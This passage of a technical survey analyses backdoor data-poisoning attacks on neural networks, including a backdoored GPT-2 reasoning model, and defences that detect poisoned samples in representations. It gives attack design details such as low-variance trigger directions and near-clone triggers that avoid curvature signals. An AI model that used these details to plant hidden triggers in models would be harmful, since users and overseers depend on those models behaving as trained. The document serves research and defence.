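The poisoned samples add a smooth hill to the score, centred on $\zeta$. Near the top, the hill is high but almost flat. Granziol calls the case where $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$ the near-clone regime. In this regime, the attack has nearly its full effect with almost no spike. A linear kernel produces a slope instead of a hill, so it has no such regime.

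### What the near-clone result covers

This result says the poisoning is invisible in the curvature with respect to the input, but it does not rule out visible clusters in feature space. The distance $r$ is measured from the triggered input to the poisoned samples, not to the clean members of the target class. A tight group of poisoned samples far from every real bird would therefore meet the near-clone condition, and a defender who looked for clusters might find it immediately.

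The assumption that poisoned samples dominate at $x_0$ fits a separate group better than a merged one. If triggered ships and real birds had the same representation, the real birds would be as similar to $x_0$ as the poisoned samples are, and we could not justify ignoring the real birds.

The result also leaves out the second term of the curvature, $(g-y)\nabla^2g$. This term is small when the score is close to the label, but with $S=0.5$ and $r=0$ it equals 0.25 in every direction. The total curvature is therefore not zero, though this term doesn't single out the trigger direction. In a deep network, the kernel compares representations instead of pixels. If small pixel changes move the representation a lot, the spike can be large even when $r$ is small.

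Granziol tested the prediction on 110-layer ResNets. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack began to succeed before the direction of greatest curvature lined up with the trigger. At higher rates the trigger often became visible in that direction, and a warping trigger left a visible grid even at a rate of 0.1%. The experiments therefore support the view that an attack can succeed at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to be visible, but not that the trigger stays hidden as the rate rises.

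### Where the triggered inputs went

Granziol justifies the near-clone assumption by arguing that neural collapse should drive poisoned samples and triggered inputs towards the mean of the target class. In PCA plots of a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poisoning, triggered inputs from all classes lie in a compact region near the target class, class 0. Groups can overlap in a PCA plot even if they are separate in the full space, but Granziol also gives the distances between class means there.

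Without the trigger, the means of the other nine classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the mean of class 0, the target class. With the trigger, they were 1.1 to 1.8 units away. The trigger therefore cut the distance by roughly 70–80%, which left the triggered inputs close to the target class but not at its mean.

These figures don't fit the simplest version of the shortcut account, in which the trigger adds the same shift to every representation. A constant shift would leave the distances between the nine groups' means unchanged. The triggered means are all so close to class 0 that no two can be more than about 3.4 units apart, so the clean means would also have to be within about 3.4 units of one another. That is unlikely when each is more than 5 units from class 0. The trigger seems to have removed much of the difference between the original classes, as collapse would.

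The measurements don't fit complete collapse either. Adding the trigger to images that already belonged to class 0, the target class, moved their mean representation by 1.9 units. This suggests that the trigger has its own component in the representation, separate from the change of class. Some of the shift may only reflect greater confidence, since the average representation also became longer. Repeating the measurement in a clean network would show how much of the shift comes from the backdoor and how much from drawing a shape on the image.

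The triggered inputs from each class were also less spread out than the clean ones. Their spread and offset together put a typical triggered input about 1.5 to 2.5 units from the clean class-0 mean, compared with 2.2 units for a typical clean class-0 image. Distance from the class mean would therefore hardly distinguish triggered inputs from clean class-0 images. The triggered inputs could still form a distinct group in some direction, but we can't tell from the distances alone.

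### How the trigger's direction and strength matter

If the trigger works as a separate feature, an attacker should prefer a trigger that looks unlike anything in the clean data. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) made this precise for a trigger that adds a fixed vector $\eta$ to the input. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks with more data at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

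The attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the length and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a long enough trigger, an upper bound on the error combines the ordinary error of learning from the poisoned data set with a term that depends on how often clean inputs lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. If clean inputs rarely lie that far away, the triggered inputs occupy otherwise empty space, and a flexible model can label them separately without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

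The best direction for a trigger is therefore the one in which clean data vary least. For normally distributed data with $n$ samples, the trigger's length has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n}$. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length works. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why triggers too faint for people to notice can succeed, since images tend to fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Their theory also applies when the inputs are a network's features, and separation in feature space then makes the attack easier.

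In this theory, a longer trigger always helps, because the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, instead fix the strength of the test trigger and change only the strength $\alpha$ of the training trigger. For a linear classifier with squared loss, they prove that the weight it puts on the trigger direction is approximately

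$$\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the regularisation. The weight rises, reaches a peak at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls.

A classifier needs only a small weight to respond to a strong trigger. Moving a poisoned sample's score from −1 to +1 takes a weight of about $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger strength in training. With a training strength of 4, the weight is 0.5, so a test trigger with a strength of 0.5 changes the score by only 0.25. The attack is therefore weak, even though the poisoned training samples are very well separated.

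Flynn and colleagues prove more for some models than for others:

| Finding | Linear, squared loss | Linear, other convex losses | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of a fixed test trigger peaks at a finite training strength | Proved | Proved | Observed |
| Clean accuracy rises with training strength | Proved | Partly proved | Observed |
| The direction of least variance is the most damaging | Proved | Observed for logistic loss | Observed |

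The proofs assume two normally distributed classes and a trigger almost unrelated to the difference between them. The ResNet-18 experiments used two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning, averaged over 25 runs. These experiments show that the same patterns can occur in a deep network, but they don't establish that the cause is the same, because a deep network can learn a new feature for the trigger and the linear model in the proofs can't.

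Seddik and Seddik add the smallest possible amount of feature learning. Their model has one quadratic unit:

$$g(x)=w^{\top}x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+b .$$

When the model is trained on clean data, $\beta=0$, so the quadratic unit does nothing. Training on poisoned data makes $\beta$ nonzero, and the unit becomes a trigger detector. This is a simple example of the shortcut account, since the model learns this feature only because of the poison.

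The detector lets an attacker who poisons few samples succeed with a much weaker trigger. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in the linear model and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ with the quadratic detector. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong with the detector. On data modelled on MNIST digits, with 1% poisoning and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the linear model and 97% with the detector.

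In their proof, Seddik and Seddik choose the direction $u$ that responds best to the trigger instead of letting training find it. When they trained $u$ too, its response to the trigger was 60–95% of the best possible. Like the other two theories, their formulas imply that triggers work more easily in directions of low variance, although their text states the opposite.

### When each account applies

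Both accounts seem partly right for a dirty-label backdoor in a ResNet trained from scratch. Collapse explains why triggered inputs from very different classes end up close together and near the target class, while shortcut learning and differences between the original images explain why a gap can remain. Longer training should shrink the gap relative to the distance between classes, but it won't necessarily make the groups harder to tell apart.

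In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned images already show objects from the target class, so there are fewer differences for collapse to remove. Poisoned and clean inputs may therefore merge more completely, though maps of label-consistent attacks conflict on this. Merging may also be more complete in VGG networks, where the finer groups disappeared even with clean data.

If the feature extractor is frozen, representations can't move, so neither account of how they move applies. The linear theories fit this case best, because the final layer can only use whatever trace of the trigger the existing features contain. Self-supervised training removes the pull towards the target label, so it gives no reason to expect poisoned inputs to merge with the target class.

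Also, neural collapse describes training samples, but an attack has to work on new inputs. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu cite one study that found collapse only on the training set and another that found it on test samples too. Poisoned training samples could therefore be closer to the clean members of their class than triggered test inputs are.

A direct test would add the trigger to clean inputs from the target class and measure how far their representations move, in both a poisoned and a clean network, along directions the final layer doesn't use. A large movement only in the poisoned network would be strong evidence for a separate trigger feature. If the representations barely moved, and triggered inputs from other classes also landed among the clean target-class inputs, collapse would be the better explanation.

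## Does merging show that an attack has succeeded?

Papers on poisoning often use a plot of merged representations to show that an attack worked. The underlying assumption could be that successful attacks always produce merging, that merging always leads to success, or that more merging leads to a higher success rate. These claims need different evidence, and part of the answer follows from how the final layer works.

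### What the final layer guarantees

A network assigns an input to the target class $t$ only if the input's representation lies on that class's side of every boundary between $t$ and another class. Every successfully attacked input therefore lies on that side, and a plot showing this adds nothing to the fact that the attack succeeded. Only measurement can show how close the input's representation is to those of the class's clean members.

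Very close merging also guarantees success. Let $z$ be a clean member of the target class that the network classifies correctly, and let $r$ be the distance from $f(z)$ to the nearest boundary:

$$r=\min_{k\neq t}\frac{(w_t-w_k)\cdot f(z)+(b_t-b_k)}{\|w_t-w_k\|} .$$

Any input whose representation lies within $r$ of $f(z)$ gets the same label as $z$, and no experiment could contradict this. An attack can therefore fail despite merging only if the representations of the attacked inputs move closer to $f(z)$ but not within $r$ of it, or if the plot shows some other group of inputs.

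Outside that radius, an image's distance from the centre of the target class does not determine its label. Suppose the network outputs the target class whenever the first of two coordinates is positive, with the target class centred at (5, 0) and the source class at (−5, 0). A trigger that moves an image from the source centre to (1, 12) succeeds, although the image's distance from the target centre rises from 10 to 12.6. If the trigger instead moves the image to (−0.5, 0), the distance falls to 5.5 but the attack fails.

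The attack's success rate is even harder to infer from an average. If every triggered input lands at (0.5, 0), their centroid has moved 55% of the way to the target class and the attack always succeeds. If they all land at (−0.5, 0), the centroid has moved 45% of the way and the attack never succeeds. If half of them reach (5, 0) and the rest stay where they were, the centroid has moved 50% of the way and the attack succeeds half the time.

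### Success without movement

When Shafahi and colleagues kept the extractor frozen, the chosen image's representation could not move, but all their attacks on dog and fish photographs still succeeded. Shen, He and colleagues (2022) report a similar case with a backdoor in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*. They took a public encoder that had learned from ImageNet by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and trained only a classifier on top of it, using CIFAR-10 images. Half of these images carried a white square and the attacker's label.

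The clean classifier assigned 10% of triggered images to the target class, about the share that belonged there anyway, while the backdoored classifier assigned 99.6%. Both classifiers received the same representation of each triggered image from the encoder, so the difference came entirely from the decision boundary.

A frozen encoder doesn't always allow this. Huang, Li and colleagues reached only 5–12% success with frozen features from SimCLR, perhaps because SimCLR learns to ignore alterations to an image and so keeps less trace of the trigger than an encoder that has to reconstruct pixels. Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues still reached 89% with a square a hundredth as large and only 50 poisoned images.

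An attack can therefore succeed without merging. Merging may still be common when every layer is trained, since most of the successful attacks that researchers have plotted in that setting move the attacked inputs.

### Memorised samples and learned triggers

A network can also place the poisoned training samples in the target class without learning the trigger. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *WPDA* at a poisoning rate of 0.004%, or two of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Their attack, also called WPDA, splits images into frequency bands and writes the trigger into bands that carry a strong signal across the dataset. They compared it with seven earlier attacks, including BadNets, Blend and SIG, a clean-label attack.

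| Poisoned images | BadNets | Blend | SIG | WPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 7.5% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 26.1% | 18.8% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% | 54.9% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% | 87.7% | 100% |

With two poisoned images, none of the seven earlier attacks exceeded 12.4% success. On t-SNE maps, their poisoned training images lay close to the clean target-class images, while triggered test images were spread evenly across the classes. Song and colleagues conclude that the networks had memorised the two poisoned images instead of learning the trigger. Under WPDA, the poisoned images, the triggered test images and the clean target-class images lay relatively close together.

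Each map has only two poisoned points, and t-SNE is a poor guide to how close they really are. But the success rates confirm the more important half of the observation, because test images that the network assigns to other classes can't be on the target class's side of the boundaries. The case for memorisation is weaker for SIG, because its two poisoned images already show the target class and would probably be on that class's side even without the trigger.

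The claim that the network memorised its training images is also an inference from the failure on new images. A more direct test would be to show the network the two training images without their triggers. If it still assigned them to the target class, it must have fitted some detail other than the triggers.

Some of WPDA's advantage may come from using a stronger trigger at test time than in training, not only from what the networks learned. With two poisoned images, Song and colleagues used a trigger strength of 6 in training and 8 at test time, after finding that a weak training trigger usually needs a stronger test trigger.

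### Which inputs to measure

Merging is evidence about a backdoor only if the plotted points are new images from other classes with the trigger added. We can learn little from the other groups, as the table shows.

| Group that lies near the clean target class | What this shows |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training samples with wrong labels | The network has fitted those samples |
| Poisoned training samples with correct labels | Little, since they belong to the class anyway |
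| New target-class images with the trigger | Little, for the same reason |
| New images from other classes with the trigger | The trigger works on unseen images, if a clean network doesn't place them there too |
| The chosen test image in an attack without a trigger | The attack moved that image, if it lies elsewhere in clean networks |

The comparison with a clean network matters because a patch can change an image's representation even in a network that was never poisoned. In another experiment by Shen and colleagues, a classifier built on a clean encoder assigned 57% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger patch to the target class. A reader who saw only a plot of the backdoored encoder would have attributed to the attack movement that the patch causes by itself.

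### Backdoored and clean networks compared

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, plotted the relevant inputs in both kinds of network. They pasted a small coloured patch on half of the training images of one class in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This changed about 650 images, or 0.5% of the subset. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the images without labels, using MoCo v2. Like SimCLR, MoCo v2 matches two altered copies of each image. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the resulting features, using clean, labelled images.

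Their t-SNE maps show 500 clean validation images from ten classes and 50 patched images. In the backdoored network, the patched images lay close to the target class. In the clean network, they were spread almost uniformly, so the patch alone doesn't explain the clustering. Across ten target-trigger pairs, classifiers using the backdoored networks assigned an average of 461 patched images from other classes to the target class, compared with 23 for those using the clean networks.

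This is good evidence that merging and success can occur together, but merging can also occur when the attack mostly fails. There were 4,950 validation images from other classes, so 461 is a success rate of about 9%. The plotted target class is Rottweiler in the paper's text but tabby cat in the caption. The attack produced 458 errors for Rottweiler and 1,480 for tabby cat. In either case, at least 70% of the patched images were not classified as the target class, although the map places them near it.

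Some of the patched images that missed the target class may have come close to it. When Saha and colleagues attacked the full 1,000-class ImageNet with Rottweiler as the target, the classes that gained the most patched images were all dog breeds, including Doberman and Staffordshire bullterrier. The patch seems to have moved images towards dogs in general, but the success rate counts only those classified as Rottweiler.

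Saha and colleagues suggest that a patch with a fixed appearance makes it easy to match the two copies of an image, so the network learns the patch as a feature of the class in which it occurs. In a further experiment, they put the patch in only one of the two copies. The average number of errors fell from 461 to 52, which supports the idea that the network had learned to detect the patch.

Shen and colleagues also used t-SNE to examine three attacks on models whose encoders were trained by masked image modelling. The first targets only the classifier. In the second, the attacker changes the encoder's weights directly so that its representations of triggered images are close to that of a picture of a truck. In the third, the attacker poisons the encoder's training images, pasting nine copies of the patch on each because the training hides most of the picture. In all three, the poisoned samples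 clustered close to the target class, and Shen and colleagues call this clustering "highly correlated" with the attack's effectiveness.

The plots can't show that merging correlates with success, because all three attacks succeeded. The same team's single-patch version of the third attack would have been a useful contrast, because it succeeded 29% of the time on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, compared with 98% for the nine-patch version.

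The map for the first attack is especially hard to interpret. If it shows the encoder's output, the poisoning can't have caused the cluster, because that attack leaves the encoder unchanged. If it shows a later layer inside the classifier, the cluster may reflect little more than the predicted labels. It's also unclear whether "poisoned samples" means training samples or triggered test images.

The second attack shows that success depends on the classifier's task as well as the representation. The attacker used the same reference picture of a truck for three datasets. The attack's success rate was 99% on STL-10 and 96% on CIFAR-10 but 68% on CIFAR-100, perhaps because 100 classes divide the representation space around the truck picture more finely.

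### Does more merging mean more success?

Song and colleagues also measured the average distance from each triggered test image to the poisoned training samples. With two poisoned images, these distances were mostly small under WPDA and larger under the other attacks. With 500, every attack succeeded at least 73% of the time, and the distances were smaller and more concentrated.

Song and colleagues plotted the distributions without calculating a correlation, and their distances aren't quite a measure of merging. They measured the distance to the poisoned samples, which may form a separate group, rather than to the clean members of the target class. They also took the features from a layer called "linear", which is the final classifier in common code for this network. If they used its output, they were comparing class scores, and a successful attack would shrink the distances almost by definition.

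In one test, the researchers kept the network fixed and changed only the test images. The more of the original image they left in the altered frequency bands, the farther the triggered images lay from the poisoned samples. They take this to mean that the original content counteracts the trigger. The attack's success rate at each setting would show how closely this distance is linked to the attack's success.

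A result from a different kind of model suggests the opposite. In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked autoencoders, networks that compress a three-dimensional shape into a vector and then rebuild it. The trigger is meant to make the network rebuild any shape as one the attacker has chosen, such as a computer monitor, so a small error between the output and the chosen shape means a strong attack.

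On the t-SNE maps, shapes with an added ball of points lay clearly apart from clean shapes, while shapes with a smooth deformation lay among or near them. The ball was the better trigger on all three datasets. On ModelNet40, which contains 40 types of object, its error was 1.1, compared with 5.9 for the deformation. Pulling the representations of triggered shapes towards that of the chosen shape could also badly damage the network's ability to rebuild clean ones. This attack has no target class and the attacker controls training, so the result may not carry over to poisoned classifiers. Still, a strong attack can coincide with greater distance between triggered and clean inputs.

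For attacks on one image, the distance between the poisoned samples and the chosen image is an unreliable guide too. Zhu and colleagues found that poisons farther away can work better, as with the polytope. Xu and colleagues propose a different predictor, a distance in the space of weights:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the network with weights }\theta-\eta g\text{ assigns }x\text{ to class }t\} .$$

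Here $\theta$ are the weights of a clean network, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the chosen image $x$ with the attacker's label. So $\delta$ is the smallest single training step that would make the network assign $x$ that label. Xu and colleagues report that $\delta$ helps predict, without running an attack, which target class is easiest to induce for a given image.

A simple case shows how $\delta$ differs from merging. Suppose only the final layer's weights change and the network is initially confident in the source class. A step of size $\eta$ then raises the target class's score relative to the source class's by about $2\eta\|f(x)\|^2$, which gives

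$$\delta\approx\frac{\text{initial gap between the two scores}}{2\,\|f(x)\|^2} .$$

The distance from the image to the clean members of the target class doesn't appear in this formula.

Few studies seem to have correlated a full-space distance with attack success across many training runs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of attacks on image–text data and tests how well six features distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones. But it computes those features with fixed public encoders, so the results describe the data, not what the attacked model learned. The networks Xu and colleagues trained would suit a direct test, because attack success varied widely across their 900 pairings of image and target class.

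### Timing during training

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) tracks a geometric measure and attack success through the same training run. The model is a version of GPT-2 that reasons through three hidden vectors instead of written steps. The attacker controls training and learns an input vector for the trigger word. The trigger is meant to reverse the model's answers to true-or-false logic questions.

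The measure is a version of NC1, the variance ratio from work on neural collapse, computed on triggered inputs. It was about 647,000 in the clean model and 56 in a finished backdoored one. The figures for individual epochs show that both the measure and attack success went up and down, although Parekh writes that the measure fell monotonically while success oscillated.

| Epoch | Attack success | Variance ratio | Distance between centroids |
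|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 2,062 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 6.8 | 43.1 |
| 5 | 96.0% | 14.0 | 28.6 |
| 9 | 81.0% | 0.4 | 220.7 |
| 19 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 163.4 |

The ratio and the attack's success rate were both lowest at epoch 9. Across three models with different poisoning rates, however, success rose from 63% to 99.5% and then 100% as the ratio fell from 983 to 196 and then 56.

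The ratio compares triggered inputs with one another, not with clean ones, so it doesn't measure merging. It can also fall without the groups becoming tighter. If the centroids in the table belong to the same groups, multiplying the ratio by the squared distance between them gives a rough estimate of the spread alone. By this estimate, the spread only about halved between the clean model and the finished one, while the squared distance grew more than 5,000-fold. Between epochs 2 and 9, the spread grew by about half.

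In the model where the attack succeeded 63% of the time, Parekh classed the hidden reasoning as hijacked on all 200 triggered questions, yet the model still answered 74 of them correctly. This doesn't conflict with the guarantee about the final layer, which applies only to the representation that layer receives. Later computation can still lead to the correct answer after an earlier hidden vector has moved.

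## How do defenders look for poisoned samples in representations?

A defender who trains a network on untrusted data has the training set, the labels and the finished network, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or whether any samples are poisoned. If the poisoned samples form a separate group inside the target class, the defender can look for that group. In most methods, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor, and sorts the training samples by label. For each label, the defender computes the samples' representations and tests whether they form one group or two. The defender then deletes the suspicious samples and trains a new network on the rest.

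A poisoned group is hard to tell from ordinary variation, since birds in flight and birds on the ground can also form two groups. Some methods need trusted samples to tell the difference, and others need an estimate of how many samples are poisoned.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which poisoned samples stand out from the rest of their class. Their algorithm has six steps:

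1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the representations $f(x_i)$ and subtract their mean $\bar f$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred representations vary most, which is the first principal component.
4. Give each sample the score $\tau_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.
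6. Train a new network from random weights on the remaining data.

The defender needs the training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, but no samples known to be clean. The algorithm as written removes samples from every class, because the defender doesn't know which one is the target. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 images from each class of about 5,000, and most of the images removed overall are clean.

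Let $e$ be the poisoned share of the class, $D$ the distance between the means of the poisoned and clean samples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable along $v$ if

$$D^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{e}.$$

The clean and poisoned samples are separable if some cut-off on the distance from the class mean along $v$ has less than a fraction $e$ of the clean samples beyond it and less than a fraction $e$ of the poisoned samples within it. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction $e$ of any group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt e$ from its own mean in a given direction. To guarantee separation this way, the two means must be about $2\sigma/\sqrt e$ apart. The condition requires slightly more, about $2.4\sigma/\sqrt e$, because $v$ may not point exactly from one mean to the other.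 At 5% poisoning, that is about 11 standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, so real groups may be separable at much smaller distances.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each containing a small trigger, to a class of 5,000. The algorithm usually removed all but a few. In the worst of the main results it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network still assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The algorithm also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets", but it failed when they applied it to raw pixels.

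### How much variance the poison adds

Whether $v$ points towards the poison depends on how much variance the poisoned samples add. Along the line between the two means, the class mean lies a distance $eD$ from the clean mean and $(1-e)D$ from the poisoned mean. The variance due to the gap is the average of these squared distances, weighted by the size of each group:

$$(1-e)(eD)^2+e\big((1-e)D\big)^2=e(1-e)D^2\,\big(e+(1-e)\big)=e(1-e)D^2 .$$

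The total variance along the line is this amount plus the average variance inside the groups. Principal component analysis finds the poison only if the total exceeds the variance in every other direction.

For example, suppose a class has 5,000 clean samples and 250 poisoned ones, so $e$ is 1/21 and $e(1-e)$ is about 0.045. Within each group, the variance is 1 along the line between the means and 4 along some perpendicular direction.

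If $D$ is 6, the total along the line is 1 + 0.045 × 36, or about 2.6. This is less than 4, so $v$ points in the other direction, where poisoned samples look like clean ones. Removing the 375 samples with the highest scores would catch about 18 of the 250 poisoned ones, about as many as removing 375 at random. The groups are six standard deviations apart along the line, so a defender who knew the line's direction could separate them almost perfectly.

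If $D$ is 10, the total is about 5.5 and the line between the means becomes the top direction. The switch happens when $D$ reaches about 8.1. Tran and colleagues' condition would require $D$ to be more than 22 here, so the condition is far from necessary.

The paper's measurements fit the formula. In one experiment, adding poisoned airplane images to the bird class moved the class mean by 6.2 units. This shift equals $eD$, so if 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in the paper's plots, $D$ was about 68 and the added variance about 380. The paper's singular values imply that the largest variance in the class was about 285 without the poison and about 470 with it. The second-largest variance in the poisoned class was close to the largest in the clean class, as expected if the poison added a new top direction and moved the others down a place.

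### Rescaling by the clean covariance

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that poison often lies in a direction where clean samples vary little, as in the example with a $D$ of 6. Their remedy is to rescale the representations so that the clean samples have the same variance in every direction. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the clean mean and covariance, the rescaled representation is

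$$\tilde f(x)=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu\big).$$

In the example, this divides the coordinate with variance 4 by 2, which reduces its variance to 1. The clean variance along the line between the means is already 1, so the total variance along that line stays at 2.6. This is now the largest variance in any direction, so the first principal component lies along the line and can be used to find the poisoned samples.

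The estimate has to describe the clean samples alone. If the defender uses the ordinary covariance of the whole class, rescaling divides 2.6 by 2.6 and 4 by 4, leaving a variance of 1 in both directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) notes that, in general, ordinary rescaling makes all directions equivalent, so principal component analysis finds the poison only by chance.

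Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which can recover the mean and covariance of normally distributed data even if a small share of the samples is arbitrary. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Their representations have 4,096 dimensions, but each class has only about 5,000 samples, so they first reduce the data to its top $k$ principal components. If $k$ is too small, they may lose the direction of the poison, and if it is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable.

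After rescaling, each sample gets the score

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde f_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde f_i}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rescaled class. With $\alpha=0$, this is the squared distance from the centre divided by $k$. With a very large $\alpha$, only the top direction counts. The first choice can miss weak poison, and the second can miss poison that spreads over several directions. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using only the top direction missed 118 of them, while $\alpha=4$ missed none. Hayase and colleagues use 4 throughout. They choose the $k$ that gives the highest average score, and identify the target class in the same way. This picked the right class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time.

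The table shows how many poisoned images the method removed with each kind of rescaling. The pixel attack uses a single coloured pixel as its trigger, and the periodic attack uses a faint wave pattern. In the versions with several triggers, each poisoned image contains one trigger, and the attacker combines them at test time.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No rescaling | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
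|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One wave | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Ordinary rescaling often helps a little, probably because the score also depends on distance from the centre. In the two-direction example, ordinary rescaling would put the poisoned samples about 3.5 units from the centre, farther out than nearly all the clean ones.

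With 250 one-pixel poisons, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 88% after spectral signatures and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125 poisons, spectral signatures raised the success rate from 63% to 83%, because the defence removed clean images and so increased the poisoned share of the class. Tran and colleagues got much better results with the same number of poisons, but they used other triggers and pairs of classes, so $D$ was probably larger in their tests.

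SPECTRE needs no clean samples, but Hayase and colleagues tell it what fraction of the samples are poisoned. The defender also has to assume that the poisoned samples are a small minority of the class.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) split each class into two groups instead of scoring samples along a direction. They reduce the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions and apply k-means, which divides the samples into a chosen number of clusters, here two, with as little variance inside them as possible.

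The variance formula also shows when k-means can find the poison. Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones removes $e(1-e)D^2$ from the variance within clusters. Splitting a normally distributed class down the middle along any direction removes about 0.64 times its variance in that direction. In the running example, the best split of the clean samples removes about 2.5. Separating the poison removes 1.6 when $D$ is 6 and 4.5 when $D$ is 10, so k-means misses the poison when $D$ is 6 but finds it when $D$ is 10.

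Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reduce the dimensions with independent component analysis, which they found more effective than PCA. It searches for directions in which the data look least like a normal distribution, such as a direction that separates two groups. It also usually gives all components the same variance, which would reduce the influence of directions in which clean samples vary a lot.

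K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested three:

- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean samples mostly get their given label, while poisoned ones mostly get their source class. The defender compares the two counts.
- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. If 15% of a class was poisoned, one cluster usually held about 15% of the samples. The defender has to assume a maximum poisoned share.
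- **Silhouette score.** Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11. The ranges overlap, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

They recommend reclassification, although it requires another round of training. None of the three methods strictly requires trusted data, but clean samples would help set the threshold for the silhouette score.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 59% for clustering the raw pixels. It also sorted every sample correctly in a set of film reviews where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". When 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class and the poison came from three other digits, it still sorted 99.9% correctly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't need to learn differences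 within a label, but must still recognise the source class in the poisoned samples.

Their tests used easy datasets and poisoned at least 10% of a class. Hayase and colleagues tried a similar k-means defence on label-consistent attacks. It removed 140 of 250 poisoned images in one test, but only 17 when the attacker used 125. They ran k-means without independent component analysis and removed samples at random from the suspicious cluster, so the original method might have done better.

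### SCAn and the variation that classes share

SCAn, which Tang, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *Demon in the Variant*, gets its scale from other classes. It treats each representation as the sum of a class identity and a variation:

$$f(x)=\mu_y+\varepsilon ,$$

and assumes that the variation $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class. A change of lighting, for example, should move a ship's representation much as it moves a bird's. In the running example, the other nine classes would then also show variances of 1 and 4, so the defender could rescale the suspect class without a robust estimate from contaminated data. SCAn tests whether two identities fit a class much better than one, and picks out the class whose result is most unlike the others.

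This comparison with other classes is also a weakness, because no class stands out when an attack targets all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested SCAn with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned and 250 clean samples per class. It found more than 92% of the poisoned images under eight of ten attacks and 66% under WaNet, but none under a version of BadNets that relabels poisoned images from each class as the next class.

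*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested SCAn with only 30 clean samples per class and usually with lower poisoning rates. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In the other five, it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms. Because the poisoning rates also differed, the drop in performance isn't necessarily due to having fewer clean samples.

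### Comparing each sample with clean references

Yang, Huang and colleagues' own method, SCR, also uses 30 clean samples per class, but builds a separate baseline for each suspect sample. It reconstructs the representation $h_i$ as a weighted average of the clean references $h_j^r$ with the same label, and keeps what is left over:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j a_{ij}h_j^r,\qquad a_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j a_{ij}=1 .$$

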